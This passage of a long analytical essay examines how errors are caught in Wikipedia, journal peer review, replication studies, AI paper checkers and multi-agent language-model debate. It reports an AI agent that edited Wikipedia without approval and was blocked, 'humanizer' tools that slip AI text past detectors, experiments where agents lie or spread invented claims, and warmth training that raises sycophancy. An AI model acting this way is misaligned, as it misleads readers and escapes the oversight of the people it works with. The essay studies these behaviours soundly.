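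After enough of these disputes, several of the group's opponents stopped editing the topic. According to Steinsson, such departures improved Wikipedia's articles on fringe subjects. But if Grabowski and Klein are right, they made the articles on Polish-Jewish history worse, because the editors who left were the ones correcting those articles. In both cases, the remaining editors would have found it easier to reach a consensus.

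The committee opened another case in 2023, after Grabowski and Klein's article appeared, and again banned some editors from the topic. That November, Klein (2023) wrote in *Exposing the Holocaust Lies on the Dark Side of Wikipedia* that Wikipedia's system of editors, administrators and arbitrators wasn't nearly as strong as "we'd like it to be". Much of what Grabowski and Klein allege, including misrepresented sources and secret coordination, already breaks Wikipedia's rules, so stricter enforcement would help, but somebody would still have to read the sources.

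### Croatian Wikipedia

On English Wikipedia, the administrators' main failing was reluctance to get involved. On Croatian Wikipedia, by contrast, a group of administrators took control of the site and used their powers to promote nationalist accounts of history and shut out editors who objected, according to a 2021 assessment that the Wikimedia Foundation commissioned from an outside expert. Grabowski and Klein see striking similarities between the Croatian case and the dispute over Polish-Jewish history.

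When the people who enforce the rules favour one side, the conduct record becomes misleading. Suppose Ed, who wanted to keep 1932 as the bridge's opening date, had been an administrator and had blocked everyone who mentioned the toll ledger. The talk page would show a calm consensus for 1932, and the editors who were right would have a history of blocks. A newcomer who trusted the record would side with Ed. An appeal to another administrator would be useless if that administrator was Ed's friend. An outsider would have to compare the entry with the ledger, or at least with what historians elsewhere had written.

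### Real sources, unsupported claims

Zhemao needed years to produce her articles, but a chatbot can produce fluent text with plausible citations in seconds. The person who pastes that text into Wikipedia may not know that anything is wrong with it.

Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new contributors, brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes running all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, about 6%, all from after ChatGPT's release. Roughly half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles.

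Wiki Education's staff expected to find invented sources in the flagged articles, but only 7% had any. More than two-thirds of the articles failed a source check, although most of their sources were real and looked relevant. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. An editor who only confirmed that the sources existed would have passed almost all of these articles. Wiki Education also found that most of the edits it reverted had seemed acceptable on a quick reading. When its staff proposed deleting some of the worst articles, other editors cancelled several of the proposals.

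Some of the claims that failed may be true but badly cited, as with Onweller and colleagues' research reports. Wiki Education rightly concludes only that nobody can tell whether those claims are true.

The reviewers also didn't examine the roughly 2,900 unflagged articles in the same way, although staff had spot-checked some new editors' citations. The study therefore can't show how much more likely flagged articles are to contain an unsupported sentence. They would be only twice as likely if a third of the unflagged articles contained one, but more than thirty times as likely if 2% did. Beginners probably misread sources even without a chatbot, but it is hard to believe that many do so in nearly every sentence.

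### A rule about how text is made

English Wikipedia's editors responded in March 2026 with a guideline against adding text from chatbots. According to a July update to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the site still allows AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting. The guideline regulates how people produce text as a proxy for accuracy, so even a perfectly accurate paragraph breaks it if a chatbot wrote the paragraph. Zhemao, who used a translation tool and made up material herself, might well have complied.

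The ban is still a sensible proxy. Wiki Education's staff spent far more time cleaning up the flagged articles than the contributors had probably spent creating them. Volunteers would never keep up if they had to disprove every chatbot paragraph before removing it, so the ban puts the work back on the person who wants to add the text.

The conduct record doesn't usually show whether a chatbot wrote something. Editors have to guess from the style or use a detector, and Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much AI text the detector Pangram misses. It also worries about "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to look human. In an example of Goodhart's law, a contributor who uses one can avoid Pangram's flag and keep all the unsupported citations.

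The ban's value as a proxy also depends on how accurate chatbots are. Wiki Education mostly reviewed articles from 2025 or earlier, and it doesn't assume that its findings will hold for later systems. In June 2026 Jimmy Wales told AFP that newer models make things up less often but that the problem is still "very, very bad". *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wales thinks AI agents could usefully alert editors to news they would otherwise miss, but doesn't trust them to edit directly. If models learn to cite accurately, a larger share of the text that the ban excludes will be good.

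Wiki Education treats a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. Its staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the contributor to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the contributor can do so, the text may go back, whoever or whatever wrote it. The organisation is also rebuilding its peer review exercise so that participants check whether one another's sources support the text. This should catch many of the failures its staff found in 2025, but it wouldn't catch the wrong year in the bridge entry.

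A contributor can also break the rules while writing accurate articles. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia's volunteers blocked an AI agent called Tom for editing without approval. Tom had written articles on subjects including Constitutional AI, a method of training language models, and complained on its blog that its edits had "cited verifiable sources". That may be true, but the volunteers didn't have to check it to enforce the rule, so the block is hardly any evidence that the articles were wrong. The rule is justified because an agent can add articles much faster than volunteers can check them, and this would hold even if everything Tom wrote was correct.

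## How many errors does peer review catch?

Scientific journals check papers before publishing them, whereas Wikipedia checks articles afterwards. An editor sends a paper to a few researchers in the same field, the peer reviewers, who advise whether to publish it and what to change. Wikipedia's administrators could fairly say that they knew no Polish history, but journal editors choose peer reviewers for their knowledge of the subject. So if any conduct rule can keep errors out, it should be "submit to review".

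Reviewers normally see only a manuscript. They don't visit the laboratory, and they hardly ever repeat the experiment. If an assistant swapped two columns of data before anyone started writing, the manuscript would read just as well. Reviewers can check some facts at their desks, such as by working through a proof or adding up a table, but they don't have to. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked its reviewers to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the form. Only level 5 describes a reviewer who checked the mathematics carefully, while level 3 describes one who is "fairly confident" without having done so. Reviewers therefore mostly judge a report and have to take the work behind it on trust.

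### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can measure what reviewers catch by planting errors, as Magnus did on Wikipedia. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight errors and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors. None of them spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later survey.

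Godlee and colleagues in effect tested two conduct rules by randomly varying whether reviewers knew who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports. Neither rule changed how many errors reviewers found, but hiding the names made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection.

Schroter and colleagues ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* and published the results in 2004 and 2008. Each reviewer received three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. In the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%.

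Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, which catches more errors. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of noticing any given error, together they would notice about 64% of the errors (1 − 0.71³). The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. In all three papers, reviewers most often reported a biased way of assigning patients to treatments.

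These counts may be a little unfair to reviewers, because someone who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without looking for a third. But *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of the reviewers of a fictitious manuscript didn't realise that its results failed to support its conclusions, and stopping early can't explain that. Reviewers also miss problems that weren't planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the gaps in reports of real randomised trials.

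Training reviewers helped only briefly. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both trained groups found more major errors than the untrained group, but the advantage was gone six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes open publishing in biology. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* attributes the improvement in review quality to the self-taught package, not the workshop.

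*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was imprecise. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection. It also found that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods and results.

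### The lichen that cured cancer

In *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (Science, 2013), the journalist John Bohannon tested whether journals that advertise peer review carry it out. He wrote a program that generated hundreds of versions of one bad paper, each claiming that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of a type of cancer cell, and sent them to 304 open-access journals under invented African names.

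He made the flaws easy to see. According to one caption, higher doses had a larger effect, but the graph above it showed the same effect at every dose. Only the treated cells had been sitting in alcohol, which kills cells. A second experiment tested whether the molecule made radiation more effective, but the comparison cells received no radiation.

By the time Bohannon published, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. About 60% of those decisions showed no sign of peer review. Of the 106 journals that did some reviewing, 70% accepted the paper, and most of their reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language. Wikipedia patrollers similarly passed hoaxes that were well formatted. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew any comment on the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

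Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so the test can't show that open-access journals are worse, a limitation he conceded in Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). He also included many publishers from a blacklist of suspected "predatory" ones, and 82% of those that reached a decision accepted the paper. But so did 45% of the publishers from a respectable directory of open-access journals. The open-access journal *PLOS ONE* asked about the treatment of animals, sent the paper to reviewers and rejected it on scientific grounds. The test reveals little about how well careful reviewers work, but it does show that the label "peer reviewed" is unreliable, since a journal can print it on its website without having anyone read the papers.

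### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested whether its reviewers agree, rather than how many errors they catch. Each time, the organisers picked a tenth of the submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. In 2021, neither committee knew that another was reading the same paper.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 26% | 23% |
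| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 51% |
| Papers rejected by one committee that the other accepted | 17.5% | 15% |

About half of the conference programme would therefore have been different with other reviewers. If each paper deserved one particular decision, one committee was wrong whenever the two disagreed. They disagreed on 23% of papers in 2021, so at least 11.5% of the decisions were wrong. The share could be higher, because both committees can make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, write in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), "Consistency does not imply correctness." For example, two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly, but their decisions could still be wrong.

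Cortes and Lawrence also split each reviewer's score into three parts: one that all the paper's reviewers share, one for how harsh the reviewer generally is, and one for the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they corrected for harshness, the shared and personal parts each accounted for almost exactly half of the variation. They call the shared part the paper's "objective quality". That name seems too generous, since reviewers can also share blind spots.

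Much of the disagreement was about whether papers were novel and important enough, which reasonable people judge differently, rather than about errors. When the 2021 organisers asked committee members about papers the two committees had split on, members called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. Four papers that one committee wanted to accept were finally rejected for what the organisers considered a fatal flaw.

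### Do published findings hold up?

A stricter test is replication, in which researchers check a published finding by asking the same question with new data. The best-known early attempt covered 100 psychology papers. The Open Science Collaboration reported in 2015 that 39 of them replicated, with effects about half the original size on average, according to Spiegeloog's *Wishful Thinking and the Current State of Credibility in Psychology* (2024).

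The newest and broadest results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to study the credibility of social and behavioural science. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. "Statistically significant" usually means that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. By that standard, 49% of the papers replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

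The figure of "about half" depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen definitions, and the rate ranged from 29% to 75%. They also chose only positive results to repeat. Some such results are partly due to chance, so we would expect somewhat smaller effects in the repeats even if the original work was honest and careful.

A failed replication does not by itself show that the original claim was false. The second study can miss a real effect by chance, through its own mistakes, or because it tested different people in a different year. For example, a 2009 experiment that showed Americans a picture of President Obama is hard to repeat today, because researchers have to decide whether to show Obama again or the current president.

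How much a failed replication should count against a claim depends on how often replications miss real effects. Suppose half of all published effects are real, and that a replication detects a real effect 90% of the time and wrongly confirms a nonexistent one 2.5% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability that the effect is real from 50% to about 9%. If changes of sample and setting hide real effects more often, so that replications detect only 60% of them, a failure lowers the probability only to 29%, which is still strong evidence against the effect but not a refutation.

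Conversely, a successful replication can make a wrong finding look right. If both studies use the same faulty questionnaire, they may agree and both be wrong, like the three newspapers that copied one press notice.

SCORE also reran original analyses on the original data, a check that reviewers could do at their desks. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers tested 143 papers and reproduced the published result exactly for 54% of them and at least approximately for 74%. In a separate exercise, at least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, each using a reasonable method of their own choice, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion.

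None of these figures measures the reviewers' error rate, because reviewers hadn't seen the new data and nobody has replicated a matching set of rejected papers. Journals are filtering quite well if only 20% of rejected findings would replicate, but they aren't filtering for replicability at all if 49% would.

Some evidence suggests that readers can tell from a paper whether its finding will replicate. Two SCORE teams asked people to predict which claims would replicate, and by the best-performing measures they were right 76% and 78% of the time. Three automated systems did not consistently predict which claims would replicate. Reviewers might do better if editors asked them directly whether they expect a finding to replicate.

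### Would stricter rules help?

Many scientists responded to the failed replications by tightening the rules of conduct. The most popular new rule is preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan of their hypotheses, measures and analyses before they see the data. A team that measures ten unrelated outcomes, none of which the treatment affects, has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the team then presents that outcome as the one it set out to study, a reviewer can't tell. If the team has filed a plan, anyone can compare it with the paper.

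In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and methods before there are any results, and the journal promises to publish whatever the outcome. This removes most of the incentive to squeeze a positive finding out of the data. In 2021 Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared psychology's registered reports with ordinary papers and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the others. For comparison, Tyner and colleagues found that about 90% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant. The gap between registered reports and ordinary papers suggests that the format lets many more negative results into print, although researchers may also choose it for riskier ideas. It doesn't show that the findings are true, since a study can follow its plan exactly and still use a badly calibrated instrument.

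In November 2023, a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* seemed to provide the most direct evidence that stricter practices make findings hold up. Protzko and colleagues reported a six-year project in which four laboratories used large samples, preregistered their studies, shared their materials and replicated one another's discoveries. Across 16 findings, the effects in the replications were on average 97% as large as in the original laboratory's confirmatory test. One of the paper's authors was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes these practices and presented the paper as a sign that the reforms were on the right track.

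Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, examined the project's own files. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they point out that the project originally set out to test the "decline effect", a hypothesis that merely studying a phenomenon makes it shrink. The results didn't support that hypothesis, and the project's paper reported them mostly in its supplement. The paper focused instead on analyses of replicability, which it wrongly described as preregistered.

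The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice cited the missing preregistration, along with outcome measures that the authors chose after seeing the data. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), Jessica, a blogger whom the journal had asked to review the case, recalls looking for the pilot studies' preregistrations and finding only a handful. Before publication, two earlier reviewers had complained at length that the paper said too little about those pilots. Like Bohannon's 16 editors, the journal went ahead even though its reviewers had noticed a problem.

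After this case, Jessica became much more sceptical of the whole reform movement, and she warns researchers, "don't expect these practices to transform your results into solid science". But preregistration also helped the critics expose the mismatch, because it gave them a dated plan to compare with the paper. In an ordinary project they would have had no such plan. The retraction concerned the authors' conduct and how well the evidence supported their claims. It doesn't show that large samples and preregistration fail to make findings more replicable. They may well help, even though this paper didn't establish that they do.

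### Mistakes in AI papers

Replications are slow and expensive, but language models have made some other checks very cheap. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at two leading AI conferences and one journal. The model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs and tables that contradict the text. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

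Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed that 263, or 83%, were real mistakes. The checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes that the team had planted in copies of its own papers. If both rates applied to the whole collection, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.83 / 0.6). This estimate is rough because the 316 flags came only from papers in which the checker had already flagged something potentially serious.

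Most of the mistakes were minor, but a few were not. One paper misstated the size of a dataset by a factor of 100. Another included a false theorem, which one of the human checkers disproved with a counterexample made of two tiny graphs. In a third, on optimal control, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

The average number of mistakes flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and it still rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper. Bianchi and colleagues blame the rush to publish and the load on reviewers, which is plausible. But their study counts only the mistakes that got through review, so it can't show whether reviewers are catching fewer or authors are making more.

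Peer review also misses fabricated references, which are simpler to catch. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding about 100 of them in roughly 50 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, or around 1% of the papers it scanned. An invented reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but looking up a title takes a minute and no expertise, and several reviewers had apparently not done it in these cases.

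### Language models as reviewers

AI systems might do the reading for reviewers who are short of time, but early results were middling. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an experiment in which Liu and Shah put one error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found 7 of the errors.

Newer systems do better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Another group, which Litvak cites, planted errors in papers from eight subjects, and its best set-up found 71.6% of them.

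These scores are far above the medical reviewers' 25 to 29%, but the papers and errors were different, and the human reviewers were reviewing alongside their own work. Nobody knows how many of the AI systems' complaints were justified. GPT-5.5 caught its 71 errors by making 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments must have been correct, since the original papers had faults of their own, but an author would need to know which to ignore.

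The systems complement one another up to a point, and Litvak is impressed by how much they do. But if the eleven systems on the leaderboard had missed errors independently, the expected number missed by all of them would have been well under one. Seven errors were missed by all eleven, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. From one paper, for example, he removed the disclosures about preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported every measure, and none of the systems flagged their absence.

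Omissions are hard to catch because a manuscript with a sentence missing can look just like one that never needed it. Human reviewers sometimes do better here. The two who asked about the pilot studies in the Protzko paper knew what such a project should have reported. AI reviewers are improving quickly, and one with enough background knowledge could learn to ask the same questions. But it would still be reading only the manuscript, so it would also miss the swapped columns of data.

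The American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have already announced that they will add reports from Refine.ink, one of the two commercial tools in Litvak's comparison, to their journals' submission process. Refine.ink caught 57 of the errors, at about $50 a paper, but it also found the largest number of errors that no other system caught.

### What review is good for

Defenders of peer review can accept nearly all of these numbers. They make a good case that review is useful even though it misses most errors.

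Reviewers do respond to real differences between papers. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, one committee accepted 49% of the papers the other accepted and 15% of those the other rejected. Cortes and Lawrence followed up the conference's 2014 submissions seven years later. Among accepted papers, they found no relation between reviewers' scores and later citations. Among the 680 rejected papers that they traced to publication elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising good ones. Citations measure a paper's influence, not whether it is correct, but a filter that removes the worst papers is still worth having.

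Catching a quarter of the errors is also much better than catching none, if the authors then fix them. A reviewer who asks how many patients dropped out may not discover that the result is wrong, but the answer goes into the paper, where later readers can use it.

Readers who check a paper after publication may be the most important defence against its errors. Review gives them a public document with a fixed text, and the rules around review can make that document easier to check. In the SCORE results, researchers could at least approximately reproduce 91% of the papers whose authors had shared both data and code, but only 38% of those for which they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Careful authors are probably more willing to share, so the sharing itself doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a requirement to share data is a conduct rule that lets other people find out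 whether a paper is right. According to the Center for Open Science, journals in these fields have tightened such requirements since the papers in the study appeared, and some now rerun the analysis before they publish.

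## Do well-behaved AI agents correct one another's errors?

Longino argues that criticism from colleagues removes errors. If so, a team of AI agents should be a good place to observe this. Agents working on the same question can read one another's answers in seconds, and can object and revise for as many rounds as their operator will pay for, whereas a peer reviewer usually reads a finished manuscript and sends back a report or two.

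Researchers usually study whether agents correct one another's errors through multi-agent debate. Several agents, often copies of one language model, first answer a question separately. Each agent then reads the others' answers and either keeps its own or changes it. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

Voting can improve accuracy by itself, as Condorcet's theorem predicts, so a fair test has to separate the effect of voting from the effect of debate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debates among five agents with a simple vote on the agents' first answers. They used seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and judging which of two replies people prefer. They tested each model in nine debate settings, which differed in the number of rounds and in who could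 read whose answers.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, best debate setting | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's average lead comes entirely from the two mathematics tests. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% for the debate setting with the best average. On the other five tests, that setting beat the vote four times, by one to three points, and tied once. But with Llama, the vote beat the best debate setting on six of the seven tests.

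Both models are small and date from 2024. Choi and colleagues also tried a larger Qwen model on two of the tests, and debate again did about as well as voting. On school mathematics, a single agent was right 75.7% of the time, the best debates 94.0% and the vote 94.3%.

### Why talking can leave the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent keeps a tally of points for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. After each round, the agent adds one point for every answer it has just seen, including its own.

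Suppose five agents have to say whether the bridge opened in 1932 or 1933, and the right year is 1933. Each starts with 6 points for 1933 and 4 for 1932, and so has a 60% chance of answering correctly. Every agent then adds one point for each answer given. On average, three agents say 1933 and two say 1932, so the tallies become 9 and 6 and the chance of a correct answer is still 60%. If all five say 1933, the chance rises to 73% (11/15), and if all five say 1932, it falls to 40% (6/15). Weighted by how likely they are, the possible results average exactly 60%.

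Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale. If pₜ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round t, then

E[pₜ₊₁ | all tallies after round t] = pₜ,

where E stands for the expected value. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets behaves the same way. Choi and colleagues prove that the equation holds if the agents whose answers an agent reads have, on average, the same belief as the agent itself. Identical agents who all read one another's answers meet this condition.

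The theorem concerns individual agents, and a vote can still improve on them. Five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 68.3% of the time. If they debate for one round first, they all add the same five points to their tallies, so they become more likely to make the same mistake. In this model, the majority after the debate is right about 67.5% of the time, slightly less often than without it.

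The model's weak point is that it counts answers without considering the reasons for them. An agent that shows a correct calculation adds one point to a colleague's tally, the same as an agent that guesses. If right answers tend to come with better arguments, beliefs should drift towards the truth. Choi and colleagues found that their agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, but agents that are better at judging arguments might benefit more from them.

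In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five agents disagreed on 1,040 of 4,900 questions. On those questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 45.9% after the agents read one another's reasoning. Reconsidering alone raised it to 42.2%, more than half of that improvement. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents debated or reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) likewise reports that debate beats voting only slightly on average, because many wins and losses cancel out.

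Models that reason step by step are harder to sway. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a small reasoning model changed 2.2 to 6.1% of its answers, compared with 42 to 90% for other models of about its size. In one test, debate among such agents reached 90% accuracy, against 85% for a single agent, at 14.6 times the cost. But some agents abandoned correct answers during the debate, and the share of questions that at least one agent got right fell from 93% to 91%. That share rose to 94% when the agents instead checked their own work alone.

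Longer debates can also make a group look more certain than it should be. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three rounds of debate produced limited gains in accuracy but increased the number of questions on which all agents agreed on a wrong answer. The number of effectively independent voters fell over repeated rounds, as the tally model would predict.

Choi and colleagues also tested two variants of debate. In the first, an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate, while wrong answers can still change. This works much better than ordinary debate, raising Qwen's average accuracy to between 82 and 84%. But somebody has to know the right answer to apply this rule, so it depends on a fact check. In the second, which doesn't require that knowledge, agents keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority. Accuracy was then 74 to 76%, which was better than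 ordinary debate but below the simple vote.

### When agents know different things

In these tests every agent saw the same question and had no evidence of its own, so debate couldn't reveal new evidence. Members of a real team often know different things. Discussion can't take them beyond the limit set by their combined evidence, but it can help someone who has seen only part of it.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, tested this with 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Each of five agents saw some of the moves. None saw them all, but their combined evidence settled where the object ended up. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 each played all five parts in every story, for a total of 360 runs. A run succeeded if at least three of four agents named the right place at the end. (The fifth agent, a key witness, didn't count towards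 the result.)

Before the agents communicated, no group had a correct majority, and more than three quarters of the answers were "unknown". After they exchanged testimony, about 62% of groups had a correct majority, and three rounds of discussion raised this to 72.5%. Honest agents can therefore work out together what none of them could have known alone, mostly by sharing evidence.

Yan and colleagues then ran the same stories again, except that the key witness lied. The share of groups with a correct majority fell to 14.2%. About half of the failed groups settled on the false location, and the rest reached no conclusion.

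The other four agents were honest throughout, but they kept repeating the lie. In a further experiment with GPT-5.5, the witness gave its false testimony and left before the discussion began. When the witness said nothing useful before leaving, 93 of the 120 groups still found the right place, but after false testimony only 37 did. In the final round, 273 honest agents were still citing the false report, and 197 of them accepted its conclusion. By then, many were repeating it from one another's messages rather than the witness's. Another witness had truthfully reported where the object ended up. The agents mentioned both reports about equally often but believed the false one far more.

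In a third of the stories, the liar invented an extra move after the last real one, and these lies did the most damage. Suppose one witness truthfully reports putting a turnip in the pantry, and another falsely adds that the turnip later went into a green bottle. The two reports don't conflict, so an agent with no evidence about the later move can reasonably believe both.

Adding three observers with no evidence of their own to the discussion made the groups more cautious. The number of groups that settled on the false location fell by 90%, but fewer groups found the right one too. That would be a good trade for a shared knowledge base in which a false entry does more harm than a missing one. All three models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning in these experiments, so they might have done better with more.

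False beliefs also outlast their source when agents have memories and publish what they believe. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had some agents promote invented claims to honest ones. The honest agents could search a simulated web, and they added supporting articles to it once they were convinced. Acceptance among them reached 96% in the worst case and barely fell after the promoters withdrew. Targeted corrections worked better than general precautions, but only reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%. Tracking each claim's lineage may also help. In Xie, Zhu and colleagues' *From Spark to Fire* (2026), software that did this stopped errors from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

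### Outvoting and convincing

False information can enter a discussion without anyone lying, because an agent may have read a bad source, as the bridge editors did. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three agents that all followed the same rules and had no instruction to deceive, though some had read a false passage about the question. The questions tested common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgement. For comparison, three copies of the same model received the same mix of passages and voted without talking.

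When only one of the three agents had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On the moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. A group like this can look good at resisting misinformation simply because two agents outvoted one.

Debate did correct errors when two or all three agents in a group were misled, beating a silent vote by up to 24 points. A vote helps little here because most of the votes are likely to be wrong. Two of the three models gained from debate on every type of question, while the third gained on some and lost on others. Even so, groups in which all three agents had read the false passage were 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that hadn't read it.

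In debates among five agents, correct majorities also won mostly because they outnumbered the agents that were wrong. Only 10 to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. If the agents were editing an encyclopedia, the majority would have fixed the entry, but most of the mistaken editors could still make the same error elsewhere.

True information had an advantage on the common-sense questions. Giving a true passage to one of the three agents produced 48 to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent did only 25 to 28% of the damage of giving it to all three. The tally model, which treats agents as only counting answers, leaves out this kind of difference, which suggests that it is too bleak. But the agents were also influenced by speaking order, which has nothing to do with truth. The others adopted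 the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

These figures are for unusually effective misinformation, because Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other models had judged to support the wrong answer. On two of the three types of question, the passages that failed this test did between a seventh and a third as much harm to a single agent.

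### True statements, unsupported conclusions

Agents can also go wrong when everything they read is true, as John might have done after Mary's answer about Valentino. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours about six news events. The models read social media posts that were each accurate, but whose arrangement suggested a rumour that none of them established. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time, often with high confidence.

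One set of posts was about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. According to the posts, a police officer was there when the attack began and later died. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths.

Consulting more agents didn't solve the problem. When five agents voted, they still accepted 59.6 to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model. When another model reviewed the posts along with all five agents' reports, it accepted 57.7 to 69.5%. The five agents had read the same posts and filled the same gaps in them, so their agreement was weak evidence. Their explanations may also have made the conclusion look better supported than it was.

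These percentages measure how often agents accepted unsupported claims, some of which may have been true. They also come from material arranged to mislead, so agents reading ordinary news would presumably make fewer such errors.

The most useful remedy was checking whether any single post directly supported the rumour. When Hu and colleagues gave the agents the result of that check, the accuracy of the agents' decisions rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. This source check is stricter than confirming that each sentence has a source, because it also tests the conclusion. It can be too strict, since several posts together sometimes establish something that none of them states.

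### Does courtesy have a cost?

Agents might correct one another more often if they were less agreeable. Developers have commercial reasons to make language models friendly, and there is good evidence that this can reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the results. They then compared the warm models with the originals on questions with checkable answers.

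The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when users said they were sad. The training seems to have made the models less likely to contradict people rather than less capable overall, since most of them did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

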